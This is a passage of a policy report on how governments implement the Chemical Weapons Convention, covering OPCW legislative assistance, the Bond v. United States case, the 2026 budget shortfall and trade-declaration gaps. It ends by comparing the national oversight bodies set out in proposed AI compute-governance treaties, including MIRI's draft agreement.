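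By July 2025, five years after the changes took effect, the Secretariat had recorded 82 members (43%) as having implemented them. This figure includes both countries that amended their rules and countries whose laws updated automatically. Another 12 members were working on amendments. The other 99, including every member without an implementing law, had either not acted or not told the Secretariat what they had done.

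Many of the countries that had not confirmed the changes had complete laws by the 2013 criteria. Since 130 members had all the initial measures and only 82 had put the changes into effect, at least 48 of the 130 either had not done so or had not reported it. In Eastern Europe, all 23 members had complete laws, but only 12 had confirmed that the new chemicals were covered. Governments with complete laws also revise them for other reasons. The Netherlands and Uzbekistan, both in the top category in July 2025, sent the Secretariat new drafts to review that year.

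The figure of 82 probably undercounts the countries where the new rules apply, because a law with a direct reference may have updated without anyone reporting it. The effect of an outdated list also depends on what the law bans. Where the law defines chemical weapons as broadly as the Convention does, making a Novichok agent to poison someone was already a crime before 2019, but the country lacks the routine controls that come with Schedule 1. A laboratory might hold a Novichok agent without the licence it would need for sarin, and nobody would have to report a shipment. Where the law punishes only the misuse of listed chemicals, the ban itself does not cover those missing from the list.

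## How the OPCW helps governments write and pass laws

According to the OPCW, 59 of the 63 governments without complete laws had a draft under way in July 2025. Its Secretariat has been responsible for helping such governments finish their laws since the 2003 action plan. It can help only those that ask, and their own legislators must still pass the law.

### From a request to a draft

Before a government writes a new law, it has to find out what it already has, and the OPCW's implementation framework describes how. Officials start with the country's circumstances, such as its chemical industry and the toxic chemicals that pass through its ports. They list everyone with a role in applying the treaty, including customs officers, fire brigades and chemical companies. Then they compare existing laws and practices with a checklist and decide which gaps to close first.

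This produces an action plan covering two or three years. For each objective, the OPCW's template has columns for the action, the agency responsible, its partners, the budget, the deadline and the status. The OPCW encourages governments to share their plans with the Secretariat, which can then offer the help they need.

Governments next choose the form of the law. Drafters can start from the 1996 model law or from the clauses in the OPCW's legislation kit. They can also ask for help from VERTIC, a London non-profit that works on verifying and implementing treaties. According to *Legislative assistance to implement the CWC*, VERTIC's lawyers help with drafting free of charge, remotely or in the country's capital, and coordinate their work with the OPCW. They may propose changes to existing laws, a separate act on chemical weapons, or an omnibus act that also covers biological, nuclear and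 radiological weapons. An omnibus act has to go through parliament only once, but more ministries have to agree on it, so one dispute can delay the whole act.

A government can send its draft legislation to the Secretariat in The Hague. The Secretariat's lawyers compare each provision with the Convention, check that the draft covers all the initial measures and suggest changes. In the year to July 2025, they reviewed drafts from six States Parties. One was Seychelles, which submitted its draft in November 2024, according to the OPCW's *Update on Events Organised by the Technical Secretariat* (2025).

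Six is a small number compared with the about 116 draft laws the Secretariat advised on in two years early in the action plan. Far fewer governments now lack complete laws, and many of their drafts have already been reviewed.

Some governments also get a national legislative review forum, where their delegates and the Secretariat's lawyers go through the comments together, look for gaps and contradictions in the draft, and agree on next steps. The Secretariat held two forums in the year to July 2025, one with Sao Tome and Principe and one with Namibia.

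### A law that was too broad for the Supreme Court

The Secretariat's lawyers check whether a draft law is as broad as the Convention. Even if it is, a national court can interpret the law narrowly, as the US Supreme Court did in *Bond v. United States* in 2014.

Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, discovered that her close friend Myrlinda Haynes was pregnant by Bond's husband. Bond took an arsenic compound from her employer and bought another toxic chemical online. Between November 2006 and June 2007, she went to Haynes's home at least 24 times and spread the chemicals on her car door, mailbox and doorknob. Haynes usually noticed the chemicals and avoided them. Her only injury was a minor burn on her thumb, which she rinsed with water.

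Federal prosecutors charged Bond with possessing and using a chemical weapon under the law Congress passed in 1998 to implement the Convention. That law closely followed the treaty's definitions, under which injuring a rival is not a permitted purpose. Bond pleaded guilty but kept her right to appeal, and the court sentenced her to six years in prison.

All nine Supreme Court justices agreed that Bond's chemical weapons conviction could not stand. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for six of them, reasoned that the US Constitution leaves most ordinary crime to the states, so the Court would not assume that Congress meant to turn local assaults into federal chemical weapons cases unless the law made that clear. Roberts did not think that definitions copied from a treaty about warfare were clear enough, and Pennsylvania could already have prosecuted Bond under its own laws.

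The other three justices, Antonin Scalia, Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito, thought the law's wording plainly covered what Bond had done. They would have ruled that Congress had no power to pass such a law. Scalia also objected that the majority's reading left people unable to tell what the law covered. This criticism is fair because the Court did not say exactly where a local crime ends and a chemical weapons offence begins.

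A drafter could avoid this problem by keeping the treaty's definition and either stating how the new offence relates to existing ones, such as assault and poisoning, or requiring a senior prosecutor to approve each case. Narrowing the definition would make the law fall short of the Convention. The problem matters most in federal countries, because where one government handles all criminal law, an overlap mainly gives prosecutors a choice between charges, though one of them may carry a life sentence.

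The difficulty came from the American constitution, so the Secretariat's lawyers could not have settled it by comparing the American law with the Convention. On such questions, a review forum has an advantage over written comments because it includes people who know how their own courts read a statute.

### From a draft to a vote

After the review, the draft goes back to the government, where the National Authority is usually responsible for moving it forward. The OPCW expects the authority to consult the other ministries, answer their questions and get the bill onto the legislative agenda. This is hard for one or two officials in a ministry, who may have no power to call the other ministries to a meeting. The OPCW therefore advises governments to give the authority a legal basis for this work before the law is passed.

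From this point on, the Secretariat mostly helps with persuasion. In April 2025 it held a conference for African members without complete laws, of which there were about 27. Delegates from 23 countries attended. They acted out scenarios that showed why prosecutors need such a law, and practised answering colleagues who think their country can do without one. The Secretariat planned similar conferences for Asia later in 2025 and for Latin America and the Caribbean in 2026.

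The Influential Visitors Programme is for governments that are close to adopting a law. It brings senior officials and legislators to The Hague along with staff of the National Authority. The visitors at its seventh session, in July 2025, came from the Marshall Islands and included three members of parliament. They raised their remaining questions about the bill, presented a plan for passing it and promised to carry out the plan at home. The Marshall Islands adopted the law that September.

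Under the mentorship programme, a National Authority that works well exchanges visits with one that needs support. Kenya's officials spent five days in India in September 2024, and Sri Lanka's spent five days in Malaysia the following month. The United States and Guatemala also exchanged visits. Of the three countries receiving advice, Kenya had no implementing law in July 2025, Guatemala had a partial one and Sri Lanka already had all the initial measures. The programme therefore also covers work that follows after a country passes its law, such as running the authority, receiving inspectors and tracking imports and exports.

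The OPCW's Africa programme, which is not limited to legal work, also helps African governments develop and finish draft laws. The OPCW has paid particular attention to Portuguese-speaking countries, and in the year to July 2025 it signed an agreement with their intergovernmental community that includes work on implementing laws. A shared language and similar legal traditions make it easier for one country to reuse another's text, as Timor-Leste did when it used Portugal's draft as a model.

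After parliament passes the law, ministries still have to write the regulations, the government has to send the text to the OPCW, and officials have to learn how to use the law. Much of the OPCW's training is for this stage, and it reaches far more people than the help with drafting.

| Activity | Date | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| Legislative review forum with Sao Tome and Principe, online | September 2024 | 5 people |
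| Customs conference for the Pacific, Vanuatu | September 2024 | 28 people from 16 members |
| Annual Meeting of National Authorities, The Hague | November 2024 | 200 people from 128 members |
| General course for National Authorities, Peru | December 2024 | 60 people from 26 members |
| Customs workshop for Portuguese-speaking countries, Angola | December 2024 | 39 people from 9 members |
| Conference on passing laws, Africa | April 2025 | 23 members |
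| Influential Visitors Programme, The Hague | July 2025 | 4 decision-makers from the Marshall Islands |

The annual meeting has grown since then. In November 2025 it drew more than 200 delegates from 141 members, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026).

### Sao Tome and Principe after the forum

Sao Tome and Principe, a small island state off the coast of central Africa, received several of these kinds of help within a year. Its government sent the Secretariat a draft law and received written comments. On 6 September 2024, five of its representatives joined the online forum to discuss the comments. The forums that year ended with an agreement to revise the drafts and stay in touch with the Secretariat. In December, the country took part in the customs workshop in Angola.

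By the end of July 2025, Sao Tome and Principe had sent the OPCW the text of implementing legislation for the first time. It had not answered the Secretariat's yearly questionnaire but had reported on its progress in direct consultations. The Secretariat recorded the country's laws as covering some of the initial measures and its new draft as still under consideration.

The clearest gain from that year is that the OPCW now knows what the country's laws contain. The forum and the contacts around it probably helped with this, although the government may have passed the laws it sent long before it asked for help. The review covered the new draft, which the country did not complete within the following eleven months. Namibia was in much the same position in July 2025, with a partial law and a draft still to pass.

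### How many laws the help has produced

The OPCW's overview lists the help governments received and the state of their laws, but it does not compare those governments with similar ones that received none. This makes it hard to tell how many of the new laws would have passed without that help.

Civil society groups that provide such help are confident that it works. *Promoting national implementation of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Walsh, Renaudin and colleagues, 2025), a joint statement to the Conference in November 2025, calls the sharing of experience "highly effective" and argues for assistance that is tailored to each country and continues over several years. It offers no comparison to support the claim of effectiveness. Three of its four authors work for VERTIC, and it also proposes that governments fund organisations like theirs. Their experience is still useful evidence, and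 the case for continuity is strong. The Gambia, Niger and Somalia have told the Secretariat that they have abandoned earlier drafts and will start again, so any help they had with the old texts may be largely lost.

The Marshall Islands is the best recent example of a country passing a law after receiving help from the OPCW. Its parliament passed the law about two months after the visit to The Hague, and three of the visitors could vote on it. But the programme chooses countries that are already in the final stages, so some of them would pass their laws soon without help. The visit may have brought the vote forward by a few months or rescued a bill that would otherwise have stalled, but one case is not enough to tell which.

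The African conference has the opposite bias, because the governments selected for it had failed for years to finish their laws. No African country seems to have completed its laws between August 2024 and March 2026, since the three additions to the top category were the Philippines, Samoa and probably the Marshall Islands. This is disappointing, but less than a year has passed since the conference, and it is too early to call the conference a failure given how long parliaments have taken over these bills.

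Attendance is also a poor guide to progress on legislation. The Philippines, Samoa and Papua New Guinea all sent people to the customs conference in Vanuatu in September 2024, but Papua New Guinea had still not begun a draft in July 2025.

Because the OPCW holds its regional conferences at different times, it could test at little cost whether they speed up legislation. It could record each draft law's progress before and after the conferences in Africa, Asia and Latin America, then compare regions that had just held one with regions still waiting. With so few countries the result would be rough, and elections or a donor's project could distort it, but it would still be better than counting participants.

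### The 2026 budget crisis

The assistance programme was short of money before 2026. At the end of 2024, the Secretariat was changing some planned events because of rising costs and looking for donations outside the regular budget. In 2025, members paid late, so the Secretariat had to take 3 million euros from its Working Capital Fund, a reserve for such delays. It narrowly avoided taking more that November.

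Members have to pay their yearly contributions within 30 days of being billed, and the bills for 2026 went out in December 2025. The United States, the largest contributor, did not pay on time. In September 2026, Gregory Koblentz, a chemical weapons expert at George Mason University, and 18 other specialists wrote to Secretary of State Marco Rubio about the $17 million the country owed for the year. In the letter, reproduced in *Time To Fund the OPCW* (Erath, 2026), they point out that the United States had voted for the budget. They also cite a July warning from the OPCW's financial advisers that the organisation might have to start cancelling or postponing inspections and other routine work by mid-August.

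In October, Koblentz warned in *Chemical Security Is National Security* (2026) that the loss of American support endangered the OPCW's work around the world, including in Syria. The United States had nonetheless paid about 20% of its 2026 contribution by mid-October, according to *США выплатили 20% от положенных взносов в ОЗХО, пишет WP* (2026), the Russian news agency Prime's summary of a Washington Post report.

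The Reuters article *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reported that the new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, told members on 23 November that a quarter of the annual budget of 83 million euros was missing. At the article's exchange rate, 17 million dollars is about 15.5 million euros, so the United States could account for most of the gap of about 20 million euros, but other members must have been behind as well.

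Dallafior said she had ordered every branch of the Secretariat to pause operational activities from 1 December, so that it could take stock and review its plans for 2027. She presented the pause as unavoidable unless the overdue money arrived soon, according to *禁止化学武器组织总干事：财务陷入困境 可能自12月1日起暂停部分工作* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. In March the OPCW had planned to increase industry inspections from 200 in 2025 to 210 in 2026 and 241 in 2027.

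An order to every branch also covers the staff who organise training and help with laws. They held 36 capacity-building events between the Council's sessions of October 2025 and March 2026. In December 2024 alone, the Secretariat held the course in Peru, the customs workshop in Angola and a ten-day emergency exercise in Uganda. A one-month pause would postpone events like these, and a smaller budget for 2027 could mean cancelling them.

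Donations are unlikely to protect the legal work. In late 2024, Germany and France paid for courses on responding to chemical emergencies, and a trust fund for similar help to Ukraine had received 8.2 million euros by March 2026. The OPCW's account of its late 2024 events lists no donor for the ones on national laws, which suggests they depend more on the regular budget.

Cutting this work would save little. Norway gave 77,500 euros for workshops and a meeting in 2005, and even several times that amount would be a tiny part of the 20 million euros missing in November.

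Reviewing a draft by e-mail or holding an online forum for five people costs little beyond the lawyers' salaries, so the Secretariat could resume both quickly. VERTIC can also keep drafting as long as its own donors pay. Visits to The Hague and regional conferences cost more because of the flights and hotels, and they are the forms of help aimed at ministers and legislators, whose support most of the remaining drafts still need.

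## Why 63 governments still lacked complete laws in 2025

More than half of the African members lacked complete laws in July 2025, while every member in Eastern Europe had them. The table shows the OPCW's count for each of its regional groups.

| Region | States Parties | All initial measures | Some initial measures | No law reported | Without complete laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 52 | 25 | 11 | 16 | 27 (52%) |
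| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 18 | 11 | 4 | 15 (45%) |
| Asia | 56 | 38 | 11 | 7 | 18 (32%) |
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 26 | 3 | 0 | 3 (10%) |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 23 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Of the 27 countries with no reported law, 16 are in Africa, nine are island states in the Pacific or the Caribbean, and the other two are Afghanistan and Syria. Five of the 27 (Equatorial Guinea, Eswatini, Kenya, Niger and Papua New Guinea) have belonged to the Convention since it took effect in 1997, so they have had 28 years to pass a law.

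Incomplete reporting may explain part of the African gap. Only 30 of the 52 African members sent the Secretariat an update in the year to July 2025, compared with all 29 in the Western group.

### The reasons the Secretariat reports

The OPCW lists several reasons why laws are missing but does not say how many governments each applies to. Some governments have more urgent priorities. Elections bring in new politicians, who have to learn about the Convention from scratch. Elsewhere, the offices involved disagree, fail to coordinate or do not know how to get the law adopted. In several countries, officials change jobs often and leave poor records, so nobody follows up on the draft. Only "a few countries" report lacking the expertise to write a law.

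A shortage of drafters and lost records are both forms of incapacity. The shortage of drafters is the problem outsiders can most easily solve, since the OPCW and VERTIC both help with drafting for free. Lost records are harder for outsiders to fix because someone in the ministry has to keep the file after the visiting lawyers leave.

An election might delay a bill by a year or two. Repeated elections can explain a 28-year gap only if the bill was such a low priority that it never passed between them.

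Low priority is the closest of these reasons to unwillingness. The Secretariat's list does not include opposition to the ban itself, but a government that objected to the controls on trade or industry might well cite competing priorities instead. Poor coordination is harder to classify, because a ministry that fails to answer letters about a bill may be short of staff or may not want to give up its control of customs or industrial licensing.

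Of the 27 countries with no law, all but Eritrea and Papua New Guinea had reported a draft. But a draft takes a government little effort. The Secretariat still lists Equatorial Guinea's draft as under consideration, though the country's last update dates from 2007. Haiti's last update dates from 2016 and Benin's from 2017.

Many of these governments take part when the Secretariat invites them to discuss the problem. According to the OPCW, 28 delegates from 14 countries attended its December 2025 conference in Sri Lanka for Asian members without complete laws. Outright refusal to legislate is therefore unlikely in most cases, but attendance does not show that ministers at home are ready to give the bill parliamentary time.

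### Poor countries with laws, rich countries without

Individual countries often do not fit the link between poverty and incomplete laws that appears in the regional figures. Burundi, Liberia and the Central African Republic are among the poorest countries in the world and have all been through civil war, yet the OPCW lists all three as having complete laws. Burundi passed its bill, although in 2003 the government had counted seven remaining stages. Liberia joined the Convention only in 2006, nine years after Kenya, which is richer and still has no law. The Central African Republic is weaker evidence because its last update dates from 2014.

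Iceland, Kuwait and Brunei are rich and have belonged to the Convention since 1997, yet their laws cover only some of the initial measures. Andorra and San Marino also have only partial laws. The OPCW says that Andorra, Iceland and San Marino, the three Western group members without complete laws, have trouble giving the legislation priority. All three answered the Secretariat in 2025, so they had officials who could deal with the subject. Iceland and San Marino had drafts, while Andorra had not reported one.

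Comparing neighbours removes some of the other differences between countries. In the Caribbean, Grenada and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines have complete laws, while the Bahamas and Barbados, which are much richer, have reported none. In the Pacific, Kiribati has a complete law, while Tonga, a somewhat richer country of similar size, has none. If money and staff determined which countries passed complete laws, the richer countries in these comparisons should have them and the poorer ones should not.

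Poverty still matters on average, given how far apart the African and Western figures are. The most likely explanation is a combination of low capacity and low priority. Almost no government treats a chemical weapons law as urgent. A large administration can pass many low-priority laws because it has officials whose job is to move them along. A small or poor one passes only the few bills that somebody pushes, and whether anyone pushes this one can depend on a single official or a visiting delegation. This would explain both the regional pattern and exceptions such as Burundi. Kuwait and Iceland would then be cases of low priority alone.

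### What statistical studies have found

The closest statistical evidence comes from studies of Security Council resolution 1540, which requires similar laws for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

The broadest study is a 2019 doctoral dissertation from George Mason University, *Has UN Security Council Resolution 1540 Strengthened the International Nonproliferation Regime?* It uses a database of every UN member's implementation of the resolution between 2006 and 2015. On average, states had carried out fewer than half of their obligations. The dissertation also uses regressions on these data to test which features of a country were associated with fuller implementation over time.

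Economic capacity, foreign aid and the activity of non-governmental organisations were all associated with fuller implementation, as the managerial view predicts. So were security interests, political will and membership of an export control group, which fit the enforcement view better. Countries with relevant industries and those that serve as transit hubs had also done more. The dissertation concludes that both theories are partly right and that combining help with pressure should work better than either alone.

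Membership of the Non-Aligned Movement was associated with more implementation of the resolution, even though the movement's members had tied Article VII to demands for economic cooperation in the OPCW. Contrary to a common suspicion, hard bargaining at the OPCW is therefore weak evidence that a government will not pass laws.

These are correlations, and in some cases the causation could run in either direction. Aid may help a government pass laws, for instance, but donors may also prefer governments that are already passing them.

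Sean Conroy, a US Air National Guard official, tested a narrower idea, that governments which respect the law at home also keep their obligations abroad. Conroy (2016), in *Keeping Up with the Neighbors*, took his outcome measures from an index of nuclear security that covers 176 countries and includes a score from 0 to 100 for carrying out resolution 1540. To measure the rule of law he used the way people hold their money:

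(M2 − M1) / M2

M1 is cash and money that people can withdraw on demand, and M2 adds savings deposits and similar holdings. The ratio is the share of M2 that is not in M1, so if M2 is 100 billion dollars and M1 is 40 billion, the ratio is 0.6. A high ratio suggests that people trust the courts to make banks honour their contracts, because people without that trust tend to keep cash.

Countries with a high ratio did better on the overall nuclear index, but the ratio had no clear link with implementing resolution 1540. A year later, *Nonproliferation Regime Compliance* (Conroy 2017) used a different rule-of-law measure, from the World Governance Indicators, and found a strong relationship with implementing the resolution. Because the result depends so much on the choice of measure, it only weakly supports the theory. The score for implementing the resolution is also flawed, because it partly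 reflects whether a government has submitted its reports.

Both of Conroy's studies found that a country's record resembled that of its region, and the George Mason dissertation also found a regional effect. Governments may copy their neighbours, or neighbours may share a legal language, a donor or a regional organisation. Eastern Europe's complete record under the Convention fits this finding, but the Pacific islands' mixed record does not.

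Conroy also studied three countries that did not fit his predictions. Argentina and South Africa had done much more than their scores and regions suggested, and Malaysia had done less. Malaysia had an economic reason to hesitate, because export controls burden a trading country, and it adopted comprehensive controls only in 2010. By 2025 all three had complete laws under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

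These studies explain only part of the pattern under Article VII, because the resolution asks for much more than the Convention's initial measures.

### Whether a country without factories needs the law

Most of the missing laws arguably do little harm. In its report on 2024, the OPCW (2025) counted 5,502 declarable industrial sites in 80 countries. The other 113 members had declared none. In many of those countries, a law on declarations and inspections would have had almost nothing to regulate, and their parliaments have other legislation to consider.

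The count of 63 also overstates the gap in criminal law. In July 2025, 150 members could fully punish the activities the Convention bans, 20 more than had complete laws. About 20 of the 63 could therefore already prosecute someone for making a chemical weapon, but lacked another measure, such as a requirement that traders report imports.

The George Mason dissertation also supports this view. It found that the states that matter most for the spread of weapons, because of their stocks, industries or role in transit, had carried out a larger share of their relevant obligations than the world as a whole. It recommends focusing on high-risk countries and particular obligations as an interim step towards full implementation.

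A country can trade in chemicals without having a chemical plant. According to the OPCW, 124 members traded about 569,000 tonnes of Schedule 3 chemicals in 2023. Only 80 members had any declared site, so at least 44 of the 124 traded these chemicals without one. About 9,300 tonnes of Schedule 2 chemicals also moved among 59 members.

Much of this trade is reported by only one of the two countries involved. In 2024, only 102 members declared their past activities, so at least 22 of the countries in the Schedule 3 trade did not. Some of them may have handled too little to have to declare it.

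Smugglers can also route a chemical through countries that neither make nor want it. *Investigating 21st Century Proliferation Pathways* (Starks, 2024) compiles more than 800 violations of US export law between 2007 and 2022, covering military equipment, dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses), and some commercial goods. The data include each shipment's destination and the countries it passed through. For dual-use goods, a country's ties to the world economy and its proximity to other countries affected how likely it was to be involved.

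The dataset covers only cases that American authorities detected and made public, and only some of them involve chemicals. Still, it suggests that trade links matter more than factories. If so, the gaps in the laws of Kuwait, Bahrain or Kenya are more worrying than Tuvalu's lack of a law, because Tuvalu has few ships and little trade that could conceal smuggling.

### Shipments that appear in only one country's books

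The clearest measurable problem is still the mismatch between importers' and exporters' figures, which the OPCW noted in 2005. According to the Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022), a transfer above the declaration threshold counts as a discrepancy if only one country declares it, or if the quantities the two countries declare differ by more than that threshold.

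| | Trade in 2019 | Trade in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Transfers of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals between members | 1,603 | 1,613 |
| Transfers above the declaration threshold | 817 | 807 |
| Of these, transfers with a discrepancy | 581 (71%) | 567 (70%) |
| Members involved in discrepancies | 92 | 89 |

In each of the two years, the importing and exporting governments' declarations did not match for seven in ten of the larger transfers. If one government declares an export of 200 tonnes and the other declares nothing, the Secretariat cannot tell from the declarations whether the cargo arrived, went somewhere else or was missed by an official.

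Missing laws are probably one cause of the discrepancies in reported trade. A National Authority that cannot make importers report has to rely on customs records or goodwill, and in July 2025 only 134 members had full rules for reporting trade in Schedule 3 chemicals. But missing laws cannot be the only cause. Discrepancies involved 89 members in 2023, and only 63 members lacked complete laws in 2025, so at least 26 countries with complete laws were involved in a mismatched shipment, though in some of those cases the other country may have been entirely at fault.

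Mismatched declarations can also have innocent explanations. The exporting and importing countries can declare the same cargo in different years if it leaves in December and arrives in January, and their customs services can classify a mixture differently. A mismatch is therefore not evidence that anyone diverted a chemical to make weapons. But the mismatches make the declarations a poor tool for noticing a diversion, because a suspicious case would look much like several hundred ordinary ones.

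Trade with countries outside the Convention carries a more direct risk when the exporting country does not enforce end-user certificates. Seven members declared exports of Schedule 3 chemicals to three non-members in 2023.

### Plants that nobody has declared

The evidence on undeclared factories is more indirect, and the most useful is still the Secretariat's 2005 search of public sources. Current inspections cannot show how many of these factories exist, because inspectors choose from the sites that governments have declared.

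OPCW inspections show that declarations contain mistakes even in countries that have a system for making them. The OPCW carried out 200 industry inspections in 2024. In three, errors in the declaration led inspectors to a plant that was not subject to inspection. In 108, inspectors recommended that the government add information to its declarations, and 11 raised issues that needed further attention. None of the inspections left uncertainty about compliance. Governments without the power to question companies probably make at least as many mistakes, but theirs would mostly be failures to declare a plant.

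Syria is the best-documented case of undeclared sites in a country with no reported implementing law. After joining the Convention, it amended its first declaration 20 times, adding a chemical weapons production facility, four research and development facilities and activities involving six chemical warfare agents. At the end of 2024, 19 of the Secretariat's 26 questions about the declaration were still open. However, the government was hiding its own weapons programme, and a law requiring companies to report to that government would not have exposed it.

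### Suspects beyond the reach of a court

The OPCW argues that every member country needs penal laws against chemical weapons because terrorists may operate across borders as well as at home.

OPCW investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that Islamic State units fired sulfur mustard, a blister agent, into the Syrian town of Marea on 1 September 2015. A field hospital treated 55 casualties, and at least 11 people had symptoms from contact with the chemical. Islamic State recruited fighters from many countries. Prosecutors in those countries could charge a returning fighter with a chemical weapons offence for taking part in the attack only if their law covered acts committed abroad.

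Prosecutors in countries without complete laws might still have other charges available. Most countries can prosecute murder or membership of a terrorist group, and prosecutors sometimes prefer these charges even when they have a chemical weapons law. In 2017, attackers used the nerve agent VX to kill Kim Jong Nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, at a Malaysian airport. Prosecutors charged two women with murder, although Malaysia had had a chemical weapons law for more than a decade.

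The missing offence matters more when nobody has died yet, or when the suspect only supplied ingredients. Before the Convention took effect, Croatia refused to extradite a man wanted for helping Iran's alleged programme. His case is still among the clearest examples of a suspect escaping because a country lacked the offence. One old case is weak evidence of a worldwide danger, but such cases are hard to find because police in a country without the offence have little reason to investigate someone who is merely storing or shipping the chemicals.

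## 2023 to 2026: national bodies in AI treaty proposals and AI law

No treaty in force requires governments to create a body that monitors the development of advanced AI, but researchers have drafted treaties that would require one in every member country. The European Union's AI Act and a Council of Europe convention require governments to set up AI oversight bodies for other purposes.

Most of the treaty drafts regulate AI through compute, the specialised chips and data centres that companies use to train and run AI models. Training a leading model takes thousands of these chips, which are expensive and come from a few manufacturers, so officials can count them more easily than software. The drafts measure a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps the chips perform.

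An early proposal, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), called for a moratorium on AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP. For systems between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP, each State Party would have to make developers show that they follow safety rules, such as risk assessments and outside audits. This clause puts the duty on the state, as Article VII(1) of the Chemical Weapons Convention does, and lets the state decide which office checks the developers.

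### Certifying whole countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) gives national regulators a much larger role. It proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. To earn a certificate, a country would have to write the international standards into its law and show that it could reliably enforce them. The enforcement condition goes further than the OPCW's criteria, which cover laws and the existence of an authority. Trager and colleagues took it partly from the Financial Action Task Force, whose assessors also judge results in practice.

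The plan leaves out AI that states build for military or intelligence purposes. In one version, each country would require three kinds of licence:

- Developers would need a licence for any model trained with more than, for example, 10²⁴ FLOP. They would tell the regulator in advance about their methods, data and hardware.
- Companies that train models with more than a set amount of compute would need a licence of their own, which would depend on their security and past compliance.
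- Data centres with more than, for example, 1,000 advanced chips would have to account for every chip they bought, refuse unlicensed customers and report those who train frontier models, the most capable kind.

The regulator would have to detect unlicensed training and check that developers had used the hardware they declared. It would need legal power to demand information, refuse licences and impose penalties.

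Under the proposal by Trager and colleagues, a country without a capable regulator could ask the international organisation to monitor its companies. They thought that smaller or less developed states could not build or maintain such a regulator, so international staff would do the technical work. The country would still impose the penalties itself, and would need a law to do so.

A country that did neither would get no certificate. Certified countries would refuse to import products that rely on its AI, and they could also stop selling it AI chips. Every certified country would have to put these restrictions into its own law. The restrictions would then apply unless governments acted to lift them, whereas normally a government has to take the initiative to punish another for breaking an agreement and accept the diplomatic consequences. Trager and colleagues accepted that the arrangement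 could unravel if a major market left.

The threat would work best against countries that develop AI. A country whose companies only use models trained in certified countries would lose little from the import ban, and the chip ban would affect it only if it wanted its own data centres. Many of the countries that still lack a chemical weapons law, such as Tuvalu, are probably in this position.

The plan relies on national regulators partly to protect secrets. International staff who examined a leading company could learn its training methods and might pass them to a rival state. If a domestic regulator examines the company instead, most of the details stay in the country.

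### The agency in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is an American non-profit that wants to stop companies from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at every mental task. Its researchers expect that a superintelligence built with present methods would probably cause human extinction. Its paper *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China.

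The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for runs above 10²². The upper limit is about a quarter of the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) kept both limits in May, and Scher and colleagues republished the agreement in July.

Article IX of MIRI's draft says that each Party "creates or empowers a domestic agency", so a government could give the work to an existing office, as it can under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The draft is more specific than the Convention about the office's tasks. The agency must stay in touch with researchers who work close to forbidden topics and explain the limits to them, punish those who break the rules, and run a secure system for reporting accidental discoveries. The government must pass any law needed for the punishments. The article sets no deadline for creating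 the agency and does not mention its staff or budget.

The forbidden topics include much more efficient training methods and better AI chips. Scher and colleagues want to restrict this research because better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by about two-thirds a year, which would gradually make limits on chips useless. The agency would therefore have to monitor people as well as equipment. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers and about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences. A chemical weapons official can start from a list of chemicals and factories, but an AI official would have to judge whether a new idea falls inside a category that the treaty's technical body can change.

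The duties on chips and training runs are in other articles, which apply to "each Party" and do not assign the work to the Article IX agency or any other office. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each government would have to find every cluster of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s (which cost about $500,000 in 2025), move the chips into declared facilities and send the coalition a register of them.

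The record of the Chemical Weapons Convention makes the 120-day limit look unrealistic. Scher and colleagues cite the American law that implemented the Convention as a precedent for controlling private industry. Congress passed that law 18 months after the Senate approved the treaty, and the first declarations from American industry reached The Hague three years after the Senate's approval. Governments that feared extinction would presumably move faster, and under the draft they would be expected to start tracking chips before the agreement takes effect. This answer is reasonable for the United States and China, which would lead the coalition, but weaker for a government that joins under pressure from them.

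The draft's timetable also conflicts with the limit. Under an appendix, authorities would begin monitoring clusters of more than 10,000 H100s on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. The appendix allows two years for clusters of 16 to 100 chips, although the treaty text gives governments 120 days for all of them.

### What happens if the agency does not exist

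MIRI's draft sets no specific penalty for a government that fails to create the agency. Another member could raise the matter. The Executive Council, initially the United States and China, could then find a violation and require extra monitoring, make the country give up AI hardware or call for sanctions, but only if both governments agreed.

The draft also lets members take "Protective Actions", which range from cyberattacks to military strikes, to stop a country from developing superintelligence. It lists the articles whose violation can justify these actions, and Article IX is not among them. The omission makes sense, because an attack would be grossly out of proportion to a country's failure to set up an office. But it leaves little between a complaint to the Council and the draft's harshest response.

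The draft's trade rules would put little pressure on such a government. They deny AI chips to countries outside the agreement but presume approval for sales between members. A government could therefore join, keep buying chips and never set up its agency, a weakness the Chemical Weapons Convention shares.

A country must switch off its chips if the coalition's technical body cannot verify how it is using them, and this rule could have more effect. A government that could not host inspectors or supply records might lose the use of expensive data centres until it could. This penalty needs no vote on sanctions, although either Council member can veto the technical body's decisions. It would not affect a country with no declared chips. Nor would it punish a government for failing to police research, since it concerns the monitoring of chips.

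### The work of a national body

The drafts differ more in their politics than in the checks they propose. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared the technical measures in eight proposals. Seven include on-site inspectors, and seven include a register of chip locations. Five require reports on how owners use their compute, and four would require developers to get an authority's approval before training. The comparison leaves out institutional design, so it does not cover which national office would carry out these measures.

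The table uses the duties in MIRI's draft, which are the strictest in detail. The draft does not specify which powers or staff each duty would require, so the last two columns are inferences from the tasks.

| Task | What the draft requires | Powers needed | Skills needed |
|---|---|---|---|
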